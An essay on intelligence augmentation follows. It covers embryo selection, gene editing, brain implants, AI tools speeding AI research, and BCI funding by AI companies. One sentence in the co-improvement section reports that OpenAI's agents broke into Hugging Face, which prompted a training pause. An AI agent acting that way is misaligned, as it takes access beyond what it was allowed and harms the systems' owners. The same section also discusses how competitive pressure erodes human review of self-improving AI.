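In IVF, doctors collect several eggs, fertilise them and transfer one of the embryos to the uterus. With embryo selection, a laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo before the transfer, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. Selection doesn't change the embryos' DNA, so the parents can only choose among children they might have had anyway.

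Those children would differ quite a lot. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the whole population and about 10.6 among siblings. The average gain from choosing the top-scoring embryo is roughly:

gain = i · r · 10.6

Here i is how many standard deviations the best of a group is above the group's average (1.54 for ten embryos, 1.16 for five), and r is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings.

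The best-known estimate, from *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014), is that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by an average of 11.5 points. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), this estimate assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among the embryos. To detect differences that large, a genetic score would have to explain half the variation in IQ between siblings. Genetic data at the time could predict only 1 or 2 percent of the variation in intelligence, according to *SRG 4*.

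Scores have improved a lot since then. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes a model that the American company Nucleus presented in September 2026. The model uses about 7 million variants, and in a test on some 40,000 British siblings it explained about 19 percent of the variation within families. The company's figure of 14.3 IQ points is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who choose the highest-scoring embryo instead of a random one should expect a gain of about half that, 7.2 points.

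Others put the accuracy lower. A critical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, gives 4.9 percent for the scores available when it appeared and a ceiling of about 14 percent. *Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy* relays a Wall Street Journal estimate of three to four points. The formula turns these percentages into gains:

| Basis for the estimate | Variation between siblings explained | Gain from the best of ten |
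|---|---|---|
| Earlier scores, according to the critical essay | 4.9% | 3.6 points |
| The essay's ceiling | 14% | 6.1 points |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19% | 7.1 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 11.5 points |

The dispute matters less than it seems to, because the gain grows only with the square root of the variation explained. Part of the disagreement may also come from the two sides using different scales. The reasoning test in the British data has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and the same person's results on two occasions correlate at only about 0.6. A noisy test makes any genetic score look less predictive than it is. Correcting for the noise would raise a ceiling of 14 percent to about 23 percent.

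Real patients would gain much less than the table suggests. Branwen (2016), in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the median number of embryos at around five, and the best one may not survive freezing or implant. With the scores available in 2016, choosing the best of ten embryos would in theory add about 3 points. When Branwen simulated two real groups of IVF patients, the gains were 0.39 and 0.68 points. The same proportional loss would reduce Nucleus's 7.2 points to one or two. Young, fertile couples would probably lose less, though few of them have any other reason to go through IVF.

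The scores also work best for people of European ancestry, who make up most of the research samples. Emily Merchant, a historian of science quoted by UC Davis, says a score for years of schooling explains about 15 percent of the variation among unrelated white Americans, 5 percent among siblings and almost none among people of color.

No child selected this way has grown up, so all the projected gains come from models. Branwen dates the first birth after selection on polygenic scores to mid-2020. In September 2026, an American advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus's evidence didn't show that the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal, and it was still offering predictions of intelligence in December, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso,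 2026) reports that professional organisations call the companies' promises premature and reckless, while scientists are divided.

### Repeating the selection

On Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions, choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten would only about double the gain. The best of 100 would gain 18.8 points, and the best of 1,000 would gain 24.3. Iterated embryo selection gets around this limit by selecting over several generations. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. It would repeat this cycle, with each round taking perhaps six months, before anyone became pregnant.

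Shulman and Bostrom estimated gains of up to 65 IQ points from five rounds of choosing one in ten, and up to 130 points from ten rounds. They gave these as upper limits because selection uses up the genetic variation it works on. Scaling the second figure down to Nucleus's accuracy gives about 80 points, which is probably still too high. Many variants in a polygenic score only sit near the ones that affect the brain, and repeated reshuffling of the DNA would gradually separate them. IQ scores also lose their meaning so far above the average, because nobody has tested a population like that.

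The main obstacle is that nobody can reliably make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. *Iterated embryo selection* reports that the median forecast for the first birth from such cells on Metaculus, a prediction site, is 2033. Branwen guessed that producing the first optimised embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million. The laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. Some parents might accept that for a very large gain, but the practice could easily stay rare.

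### Changing an adult brain

A treatment for adults could reach people who already work on AI. The most detailed proposal is probably a 2023 LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman. They suggested using viruses or fatty particles to carry gene editors into adults' brains, where the editors would change hundreds of genetic variants linked to intelligence.

Branwen's arithmetic for embryos shows why the proposal needs so many edits. One helpful variant adds about 0.2 IQ points, but as few as one in ten of the variants that predict intelligence may cause the difference. At that rate, five edits, which Branwen thought might be the most anyone could make safely, would add 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1 points. Five hundred would add 10 points, or more if researchers got better at identifying the causal variants.

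An adult would probably benefit less than an embryo from the same edits. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, points out that much of the variation in ability comes from early brain development, including genes that are active then. Editing an adult's genes can't change how the brain developed before birth. Shulman was explaining why he doubted that implants would greatly improve adult brains, but the objection applies to gene editing too.

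But adult brains aren't completely fixed. In 2023, researchers reported that a single injection of klotho, a protein that declines with age, improved memory in old monkeys. Some intelligence-related genes may also matter throughout life, but nobody knows how much of the total effect comes from them. Delivering gene edits to the brain is another obstacle. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby with a dangerous metabolic disease a custom-made gene editor that corrected a single gene in his liver. The fatty particles that carried the editor naturally collect in the liver, whereas an intelligence treatment would have to make hundreds of changes in billions of neurons.

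Electrical stimulation is much easier to try, but the results in healthy people are mostly weak. In 2015, Horvath, Forte and Carter pooled studies of single sessions of weak direct current through the scalp and found no reliable effect on healthy adults' thinking. Repeated sessions may work better. In 2022, Grover and colleagues gave 150 people aged 65 to 88 rhythmic stimulation for 20 minutes on each of four days, and found improvements in memory for word lists that lasted at least a month. But remembering more words doesn't necessarily mean having better research ideas, and a 30-year-old researcher may have less room to improve.

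The evidence on implants comes from people with epilepsy whose doctors had already put electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated the temporal lobe of 25 patients when a program predicted they would fail to store a word, and recall rose by about 15 percent. Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring area in 49 patients and made their memory worse. The timing and location of the stimulation clearly matter. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the 2018 experiment may have repaired a deficit. There seems to be no published case of an implant improving a healthy person's reasoning or memory.

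### What more ability does for research

Long-running evidence on ability and achievement comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971. The study identified children of about 13 who scored in the top 1 percent on a mathematics test meant for much older students, and followed them for decades. By their early fifties, 1,650 of them had together produced more than 7,500 scholarly articles and 681 patents.

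Even within this group, higher scores were associated with greater achievement. Robertson and colleagues (2010) compared the top and bottom quarters of the top 1 percent about 25 years after the test. The top quarter had roughly five times the odds of having published research in science or technology and three times the odds of holding a patent. On a normal curve, the two quarters differ by about 11 IQ points on average, almost exactly the gain Shulman and Bostrom hoped to get from one round of selection. At that rate, 7 points would double the odds of a patent. The conversion to IQ points is approximate because the test measured mathematical ability.

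Mathematical Olympiad results cover more extreme levels of ability. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule followed several thousand people who competed as teenagers between 1981 and 2000. The contest is scored out of 42, and each extra point was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics papers and 4.5 percent more citations later on. Over ten points, this compounds to about 29 percent more papers and 55 percent more citations. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely as people with PhDs from top-ten mathematics departments to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

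None of this proves that raising someone's ability would raise their output by the same amount. A teenager who loves mathematics will practise more, score higher and write more papers, even if talent has little to do with it. Winning a medal could also help a contestant's career. Agarwal and Gaule checked for this by comparing contestants just above and just below the medal cut-offs, and found that a medal by itself made little difference. Where contestants came from mattered much more. Those from low-income countries went on to publish 34 percent fewer papers than equally high scorers from rich countries. Moving some of them to better universities might therefore do as much for mathematics as a moderate genetic gain in ability, and would work decades sooner.

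Comparing siblings removes many of the differences between families. Aghion and colleagues (2017) linked Finnish men's military IQ tests to patent records, and higher IQ still predicted becoming an inventor when they compared brothers close in age. Polygenic scores allow an even cleaner comparison, because siblings inherit their genetic variants from their parents at random. Among British siblings, those whose polygenic score for ability is one standard deviation higher get about 0.15 standard deviations more education on average. So at least some of the link is causal. The effect on education looks smaller than the Olympiad results might suggest, though the score captures only part of ability and education isn't research.

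### A few extreme talents, or many slightly better ones

Bostrom once argued that a drug that improved the thinking of 10 million scientists by 1 percent would add about as much to science as 100,000 more scientists. Today's scientists could take such a drug. Embryo selection can't enhance them, and so few parents would use it that its effect on average intelligence would be tiny for a long time.

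A gain of 7.2 IQ points would have a larger effect at the high extreme. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If a whole population gained 7.2 points, about one in 170 would, more than four times as many. The number above 160 would rise almost sevenfold. If only 1 percent of the 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year gained 7.2 points, and those babies had parents of average ability, about 160 more of each year's babies would grow up to have IQs above 145. About 4,900 would have passed that mark anyway, so the increase would be roughly 3 percent.

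Iterated selection could have a bigger effect with far fewer people, if it worked. Ideas are easy to copy, so a field can benefit from one exceptional researcher as soon as that person publishes. Only eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer. If progress depends mainly on finding a few ideas like that, fifty people far beyond today's best researchers might matter more than fifty thousand who are slightly better than average. The Fields Medal figures are consistent with this, but they may not apply to AI, because AI researchers need chips as well as the time and paper that mathematicians mostly rely on.

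The need for computing power is the strongest reason to expect less from talent in AI than in mathematics. A brilliant researcher can choose better experiments, but the laboratory still needs enough computing power to run them. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily AI companies could substitute research staff for computing, using data on four companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, the two replaced each other easily, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they hardly did so at all. If the second version is right, better researchers would soon be limited by computing power, and b would fall towards zero.

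The transformer doesn't clearly support either side, because it was a clever idea that succeeded largely by suiting parallel chips. Smarter researchers might find other ways to get more from the same computing power, so a shortage of chips could make talent more valuable for a while. This probably couldn't continue indefinitely, because researchers would still have to test their ideas at full scale.

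### When the gain would arrive

A child from an embryo selected this month would turn 20 in 2047 and might finish a PhD at 27, in 2054. Gifted people sometimes do important AI research in their early twenties, so the child could contribute a few years earlier.

Iterated selection would take longer. Metaculus forecasts that the first baby from stem-cell eggs or sperm will be born in 2033. If that is right and a laboratory immediately starts ten six-month rounds of selection, the first enhanced children would be born around 2039 and turn 20 around 2059. That schedule leaves no time for safety studies of the earlier babies.

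AI companies want to automate the rest of their research soon. In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, when a child selected now would be a baby. Companies often miss such targets, but in a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers collectively gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, the year the child would turn 20. Selected children could contribute much to AI progress only if it were much slower than most of the field expects.

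Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive later, in 2060. Selected children start work in 2054 and raise the number of top researchers by 3 percent. If research talent rises in proportion and b is 0.3, AI progress speeds up by about 1 percent for six years, and AGI arrives three weeks early. If all parents had used selection and gained the full 7.2 points, the same calculation would bring AGI forward by about two years. Both estimates are too high because they treat all researchers as members of the selected generation, when most researchers in 2054 will have been born long before it.

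Shulman also expects little from the available enhancements before AGI, and thinks genetic engineering matters only to people betting on long AI timelines. In 2014, without considering AI, he and Bostrom had already judged that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years.

Adult gene editing would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but it would still need a delivery method, animal studies and human trials. If the first trial for intelligence began in 2032 and the treatment moved no faster than Synchron's implant, which has not reached the market seven years after its first trial began, it would still be experimental in 2039. Volunteers might try it earlier, as Pearce hoped. Any AI researchers among them could use any gain immediately, but they would risk side effects that were not yet known.

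## AI tools as a form of intelligence augmentation

Software avoids most of the delays that hold back gene editing and implants. An AI researcher who gets a better assistant can start using it the same day, and may use it to build the next one. This is the only feedback loop between AI and augmentation that is clearly running today. It is less clear how much the loop speeds up AI, and how long people will remain important to it.

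### From one model to the next

Suppose a researcher suspects that filtering the training text differently would produce a better model. A few years ago, the researcher would have spent days writing the filter, starting trial runs and fixing crashes to test this. Now the researcher describes the idea to an AI agent, which writes the code, trains some small models and reports the results. The researcher then decides whether to drop the idea, change it or try it at a larger scale. If it keeps working, the laboratory uses it to train the next model, which becomes everyone's new assistant. The lag between finding an improvement and having it in the assistant is the time between models, which is now a matter of months.

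Much of the help AI tools provide is with mundane failures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the company's model, Claude, some text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the cause, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

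By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. Google's figure for new code was 75 percent in April, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

Code is only part of research, so these percentages don't give AI's share of the whole. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures working time instead. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own, which would put AI's share of the total working time at about three-quarters. But an hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. AI seems to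 do most of the execution in AI research, while people still choose most of the questions.

### Does faster code mean faster research?

The most careful early test found that AI slowed software developers down. METR ran the trial in early 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes its design. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed it had sped them up by about 20 percent.

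METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the ten developers who had been in the first trial, and by 4 percent for the new ones. Neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and this skewed the experiment. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

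Survey respondents report larger gains, but the first trial is a good reason to distrust their estimates. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more value they produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Gains in speed can overstate gains in value because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard for their data. METR's staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

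Scientists in general report saving less time. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that Codreanu and colleagues found an average saving of nearly seven hours a week, counting only scientists who said they saved time. Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week would make a scientist about 18 percent faster. Codreanu told Hall that 46 percent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking AI's output.

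Checking also limits how much companies gain from AI tools. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity more than they raised the firms' software output. At firms that used agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

For AI research itself, the best available estimate starts from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure the company calls almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, converts it into research output with a standard economic formula:

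researcher's gain = M^β

M is how many times more code a researcher produces with AI, and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, a researcher gets 2.83 times as much done. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, M should be 4, and the researcher gets only twice as much done. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagree with it. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code, which probably makes the estimate too low, and that the extra code is worth writing, which may make it too high.

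AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' output does, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a suggestion that progress depends on researchers' output raised to the power 0.55. Multiplying that output by 2.5 would then make progress about 1.66 times as fast with the same chips. With an exponent of 0.3, the value of b in the earlier examples of the two-equation model, progress would be about 1.3 times as fast. Both numbers are rough, but either is far more than anyone can claim for implants or embryo selection. In April 2026, Anthropic assessed the speedup as "well short of" a doubling.

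### When the assistant chooses the experiments

When an AI assistant writes the code, the researcher still decides what to try. Anthropic tested whether Claude could take over some of those decisions. Its staff collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64 percent. But these moments were chosen because the human had done badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

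*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts more fairly. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at least two of them attempted each of the eight open-ended AI research tasks. The expert or model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. A model's score was the chip time it needed to match the best expert on the task.

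The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, about every 15 months. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, about 32 times as much.

The experts in this contest were already augmented, since an AI agent did their coding. The contest therefore compared a person working with an AI to one AI working with another, and the two AIs won. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let the experts use AI to design experiments, so we don't know whether a person and Opus 5.5 planning together would have beaten Opus 5.5 alone.

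The tasks also suited AI because each came with a fast, reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though the sample was too small to be sure of the drop. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance before trusting a small improvement, while one leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions.

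TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, which may be the most valuable part of research. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing this. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with them 60 percent of the time at its highest reasoning effort. At low effort it agreed 48 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Other researchers agree with them an estimated 77 percent of the time.

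Anthropic argues that being better at choosing problems may not protect the human role for long, because ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that's right, AI could take over most of what drives progress without ever becoming good at choosing problems.

### Why the pair can do better while the person adds less

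What a person adds to a team with an AI is the team's output minus what the AI would have produced alone. These invented numbers show how it can shrink while the team improves:

| Stage | AI alone | Person with AI | Added by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Strong AI | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Stronger AI | 20 | 19 | −1 |

The person in the last row is more productive than ever but also makes the AI less effective, perhaps by overruling its good decisions or just by taking time to read them.

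Chess went through something like these stages. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They used three ordinary computers and beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player.

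For years people cited that tournament as evidence that a human and a machine together would beat either alone. But the programs kept improving, and a person who overrules a top program today is far more likely to be making a mistake than correcting one. In elite correspondence chess, where players may use programs and think for days, almost every game is now a draw, so people can add very little.

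Human help stayed useful in chess for some years after 1997, perhaps a decade or more. The period might be longer in AI research, which has no fixed rules and no exact definition of winning. It might also be shorter, because AI tools could speed up the development of better AI, whereas chess programs didn't speed up the development of better chess programs.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two combined. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people alone did better than the AI, and to worsen results when the AI alone did better. Most of the experiments used short tasks and older systems, and few participants had much practice working with AI, so people skilled at working with it might get better results.

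As AI does more of the research, people play a smaller part in the two-equation model's feedback loop, until improving an AI assistant amounts to AI speeding up its own development.

### Learning less by doing less

Erler and Müller's distinction between a tool and a true enhancement matters because using a tool can leave people less able when they work without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Classes that practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4 solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than classes without AI, but scored 17 percent lower than those classes on a later exam taken without AI. A tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more, and exam scores were about the same as for classes that had never had AI.

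AI assistance can also hinder professionals' learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers working with Anthropic, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, and averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who only had it write the code.

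These studies show people failing to learn something new. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is weaker. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors before and after they started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 percent. But the study wasn't randomized, and the patients or the workload may have changed too.

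Using AI can also improve people's unaided skills. Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that the quality of their decisions improved markedly after AI programs surpassed them. The players studied the programs' moves but had to compete without help, so they had a strong incentive to learn. A researcher who has a deadline and can always use an AI assistant has much less incentive to learn.

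New staff at Anthropic traditionally began with small, well-defined tasks and moved on to choosing problems as they gained experience. Claude now does many of the small tasks. If people develop judgement partly by doing that work, AI laboratories may be relying on the judgement of experienced staff without developing it in new staff, just when judgement is most of what they still need from people.

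### Aiming for joint improvement

Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI research laboratory, argue for deliberately keeping people involved in research in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They call their goal "co-improvement", meaning that the researchers' knowledge and abilities grow along with the AI's. Laboratories already improve models' coding by building benchmarks and training models to score higher on them. Weston and Foerster propose doing the same for collaboration, with benchmarks and training data for finding problems together, designing experiments, and working out why something failed.

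They argue that this would be both faster and safer than building AI that improves itself alone. It would be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things, and the field still needs major new ideas. Earlier ideas of this kind took human researchers years of false starts to find. It would be safer because people could see where the research was heading and redirect it. A fully autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, whereas a team of people and AI could use the AI's growing ability to help solve safety problems as they appear.

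The argument about speed holds only while the person adds something. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, and they expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. After that point, keeping people involved would slow progress, and a laboratory would have to accept the delay for the sake of safety.

Competition makes that delay hard to accept. Suppose AI can finish a round of experiments in an hour, and a company insists on a day of human review after each one. It will complete about one round a day, while a rival that skips the review completes 24. The rival will waste some rounds on errors that a reviewer would have caught, but it can waste many and still be ahead. Anthropic already describes human code review as a bottleneck. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes a post by Jacob Coxon, who worked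 at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning, which says that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

A company could keep people in charge of a few major decisions, such as whether to train or release a model, which would slow research much less than having them review every experiment. OpenAI says its people still make those decisions, and it paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But people who no longer follow the research in detail would have to rely on AI's account of it when they decide.

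Weston and Foerster don't explain how a laboratory that kept people involved would avoid falling behind one that didn't. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that stopping alone would mostly change which developer leads. By the same reasoning, a co-improvement rule that people must take part in AI research would probably last only if it bound every leading laboratory and outsiders could check that they were following it.

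## Money, people and state programmes that link the two fields

AI companies can speed up brain technology without contributing any science, by funding it and increasing demand for it. Someone who expects machines to become more intelligent than people may want to enhance their own brain, or may invest in a company that promises to make this possible. Better AI also makes a BCI more useful, since a paralysed person who can move a cursor with one can now start an AI agent. In the two-equation model, an AI boom that paid for brain research would raise the constant c even if neither field learned anything from the other.

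For healthy users, the argument that an interface is useful may weaken as agents improve. If someone spends one minute instructing an agent that then works for five minutes, an interface that halved the instruction time would save 8 percent of the total time. If the agent worked for eight hours, the same interface would save about 0.1 percent.

### Merge Labs

Merge Labs, a research company in the San Francisco Bay Area, owes its funding fairly directly to AI progress. Three of its six co-founders are scientists. Mikhail Shapiro is a professor at the California Institute of Technology, and Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman co-founded Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that images the brain with ultrasound. The other three, Sam Altman, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, know one another through the identity-verification project World. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, Blania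 says he began thinking about brain-computer interfaces because he expected AGI, possibly very soon, and decided that a device to help people use it was "equally important as AGI itself".

The scientists had wanted to build such a device for years, so they didn't need AI to give them the idea, but they needed backers. In January 2026 Merge announced a seed round of $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game executive Gabe Newell and others. *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round* (Gülen, 2026) reports that OpenAI invested the most, at a valuation of $850 million.

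In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI justifies the investment by arguing that computing becomes more useful each time people get a more direct way to express what they want. It expects BCIs to give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. It also expects AI to speed up Merge's work in bioengineering, neuroscience and device design, and later to interpret users' intentions from limited, noisy signals. The two companies plan to work together on scientific foundation models. The deal therefore combines funding with the more direct help that AI already gives to decoders and protein design.

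Merge wants to reach far more neurons than electrodes can, without putting anything solid into brain tissue. Electrodes detect only the neurons near them, while ultrasound can pass through many centimetres of brain. Norman says it can resolve details of about 100 microns. A cube of human cortex that wide holds a few dozen neurons, so ultrasound alone can't pick out single cells. It also mostly detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons' activity.

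Merge therefore plans to add proteins that make a neuron's activity visible to ultrasound, much as the sensor proteins in animal experiments glow when a neuron fires. The founders haven't explained how they would get the proteins into the brain, but gene therapy is the likely method. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. The first ultrasound device might have to sit on the membrane around the brain, which would require surgery. Healthy customers might find gene therapy in the brain just as hard to accept as an implant.

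Merge Labs has made modest progress publicly since January. It started the year with a couple of dozen employees, and its hiring page describes it as a "small, dense team". BCI Intel's online tracker entry, *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, lists the device as pre-clinical, with no published human data. Blania expects the work to take many years.

### Neuralink

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, partly because he worried about AI. In a 2017 interview quoted in Bashkansky (2026), *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, he argued that an AI connected closely enough to its user would be part of that person.

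PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $1.24 billion of investment in Neuralink, including $650 million in June 2025. Investors in that round included G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, according to InnovationAus' *Neuralink raises $1bn in latest funding as clinical trials begin*. Oman's sovereign wealth fund invested an undisclosed amount in Neuralink in May 2026.

The June 2025 round valued Neuralink at $9 billion, according to *马斯克旗下Neuralink估值突破420亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Business Insider reported that by July 2026, employees and early investors were selling shares at prices that valued the company at $29 billion to $42 billion. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had gone public in June, and investors were eager to buy into his other businesses. One venture capitalist's clients wanted Neuralink shares "at any price". The money from these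 sales goes to the sellers, not Neuralink, but a higher share price should help the company raise money later.

The trials have grown much more slowly than the valuation. UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* describes seven operations at one London hospital between October and December 2025, a large share of the total at that time. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Neuralink showed a participant steering an electric wheelchair, and that another study is testing control of a robotic arm. Musk's target was 1,000 implants by the end of 2026. The company has raised roughly $40 million for each of its 30 or so participants, so a lack of money is probably not slowing it down.

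Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Electrek (2026) reports that xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla, Musk's car company, in 2025, so his businesses can support one another on a large scale. Neuralink's connection with xAI looks much smaller. One Neuralink user with ALS has used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to suggest replies in conversation so that he doesn't have to compose every word.

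### The conflict of interest

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which is trying to build AGI, and co-founded Merge Labs, which may one day sell people a way to keep up with it. If OpenAI's products make people feel outpaced, more of them may want what Merge is developing. When OpenAI invested in Merge's seed round, Altman also had an interest in the price, because a higher valuation would make any Merge shares he held worth more. *TechCrunch*'s report, *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman's brain computer interface startup Merge Labs*, called the deal circular.

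OpenAI says Altman co-founded Merge "in a personal capacity". But a personal stake in an employer's decision is what creates a conflict of interest, so this doesn't remove it. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement who negotiated the price or whether Altman stayed out of the decision.

There are two reasons not to infer too much from this. Altman wrote in 2017, long before Merge existed, that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", so he didn't adopt the view to sell a product. And investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, nearly 600 times Merge's valuation, so OpenAI has little reason to change its AI plans for Merge's sake.

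Even if Altman sincerely believes the merging argument, he has a reason to be less critical of it than an outsider would be. Slowing AI down would also keep people from being outpaced, but it would cost OpenAI revenue. An implant would let OpenAI continue at full speed and could make Altman money as well.

Musk is in a similar position, and SpaceX responded by warning investors. Its May 2026 filing lists his attention to Neuralink and other companies as a risk (Washington Technology, *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk*, 2026). SpaceX also says that nothing restricts him from competing with it directly (The Verge Today, 2026). The warning helps shareholders but doesn't protect people who have to judge his claims about AI and implants.

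### State programmes

China has linked the two fields more deliberately than any other country. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a national effort to combine AI and neuroscience. The effort covered brain-inspired AI, maps of the brain's connections, and BCIs. A second CSET study, from 2024, covers Chinese BCI research for healthy people, including work on cognitive enhancement. Chinese ethics guidelines from the same year allow some research of this kind if regulators supervise it strictly and the benefit is clear.

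The China Brain Project, which began in 2021 with a reported budget of 5 billion yuan (about $750 million), combines basic research on cognition with work on brain diseases and brain-inspired computing. In 2014, the Chinese Academy of Sciences had set up a centre in Shanghai that brought neuroscientists and AI researchers together. Researchers from that centre later founded the implant company StairMed.

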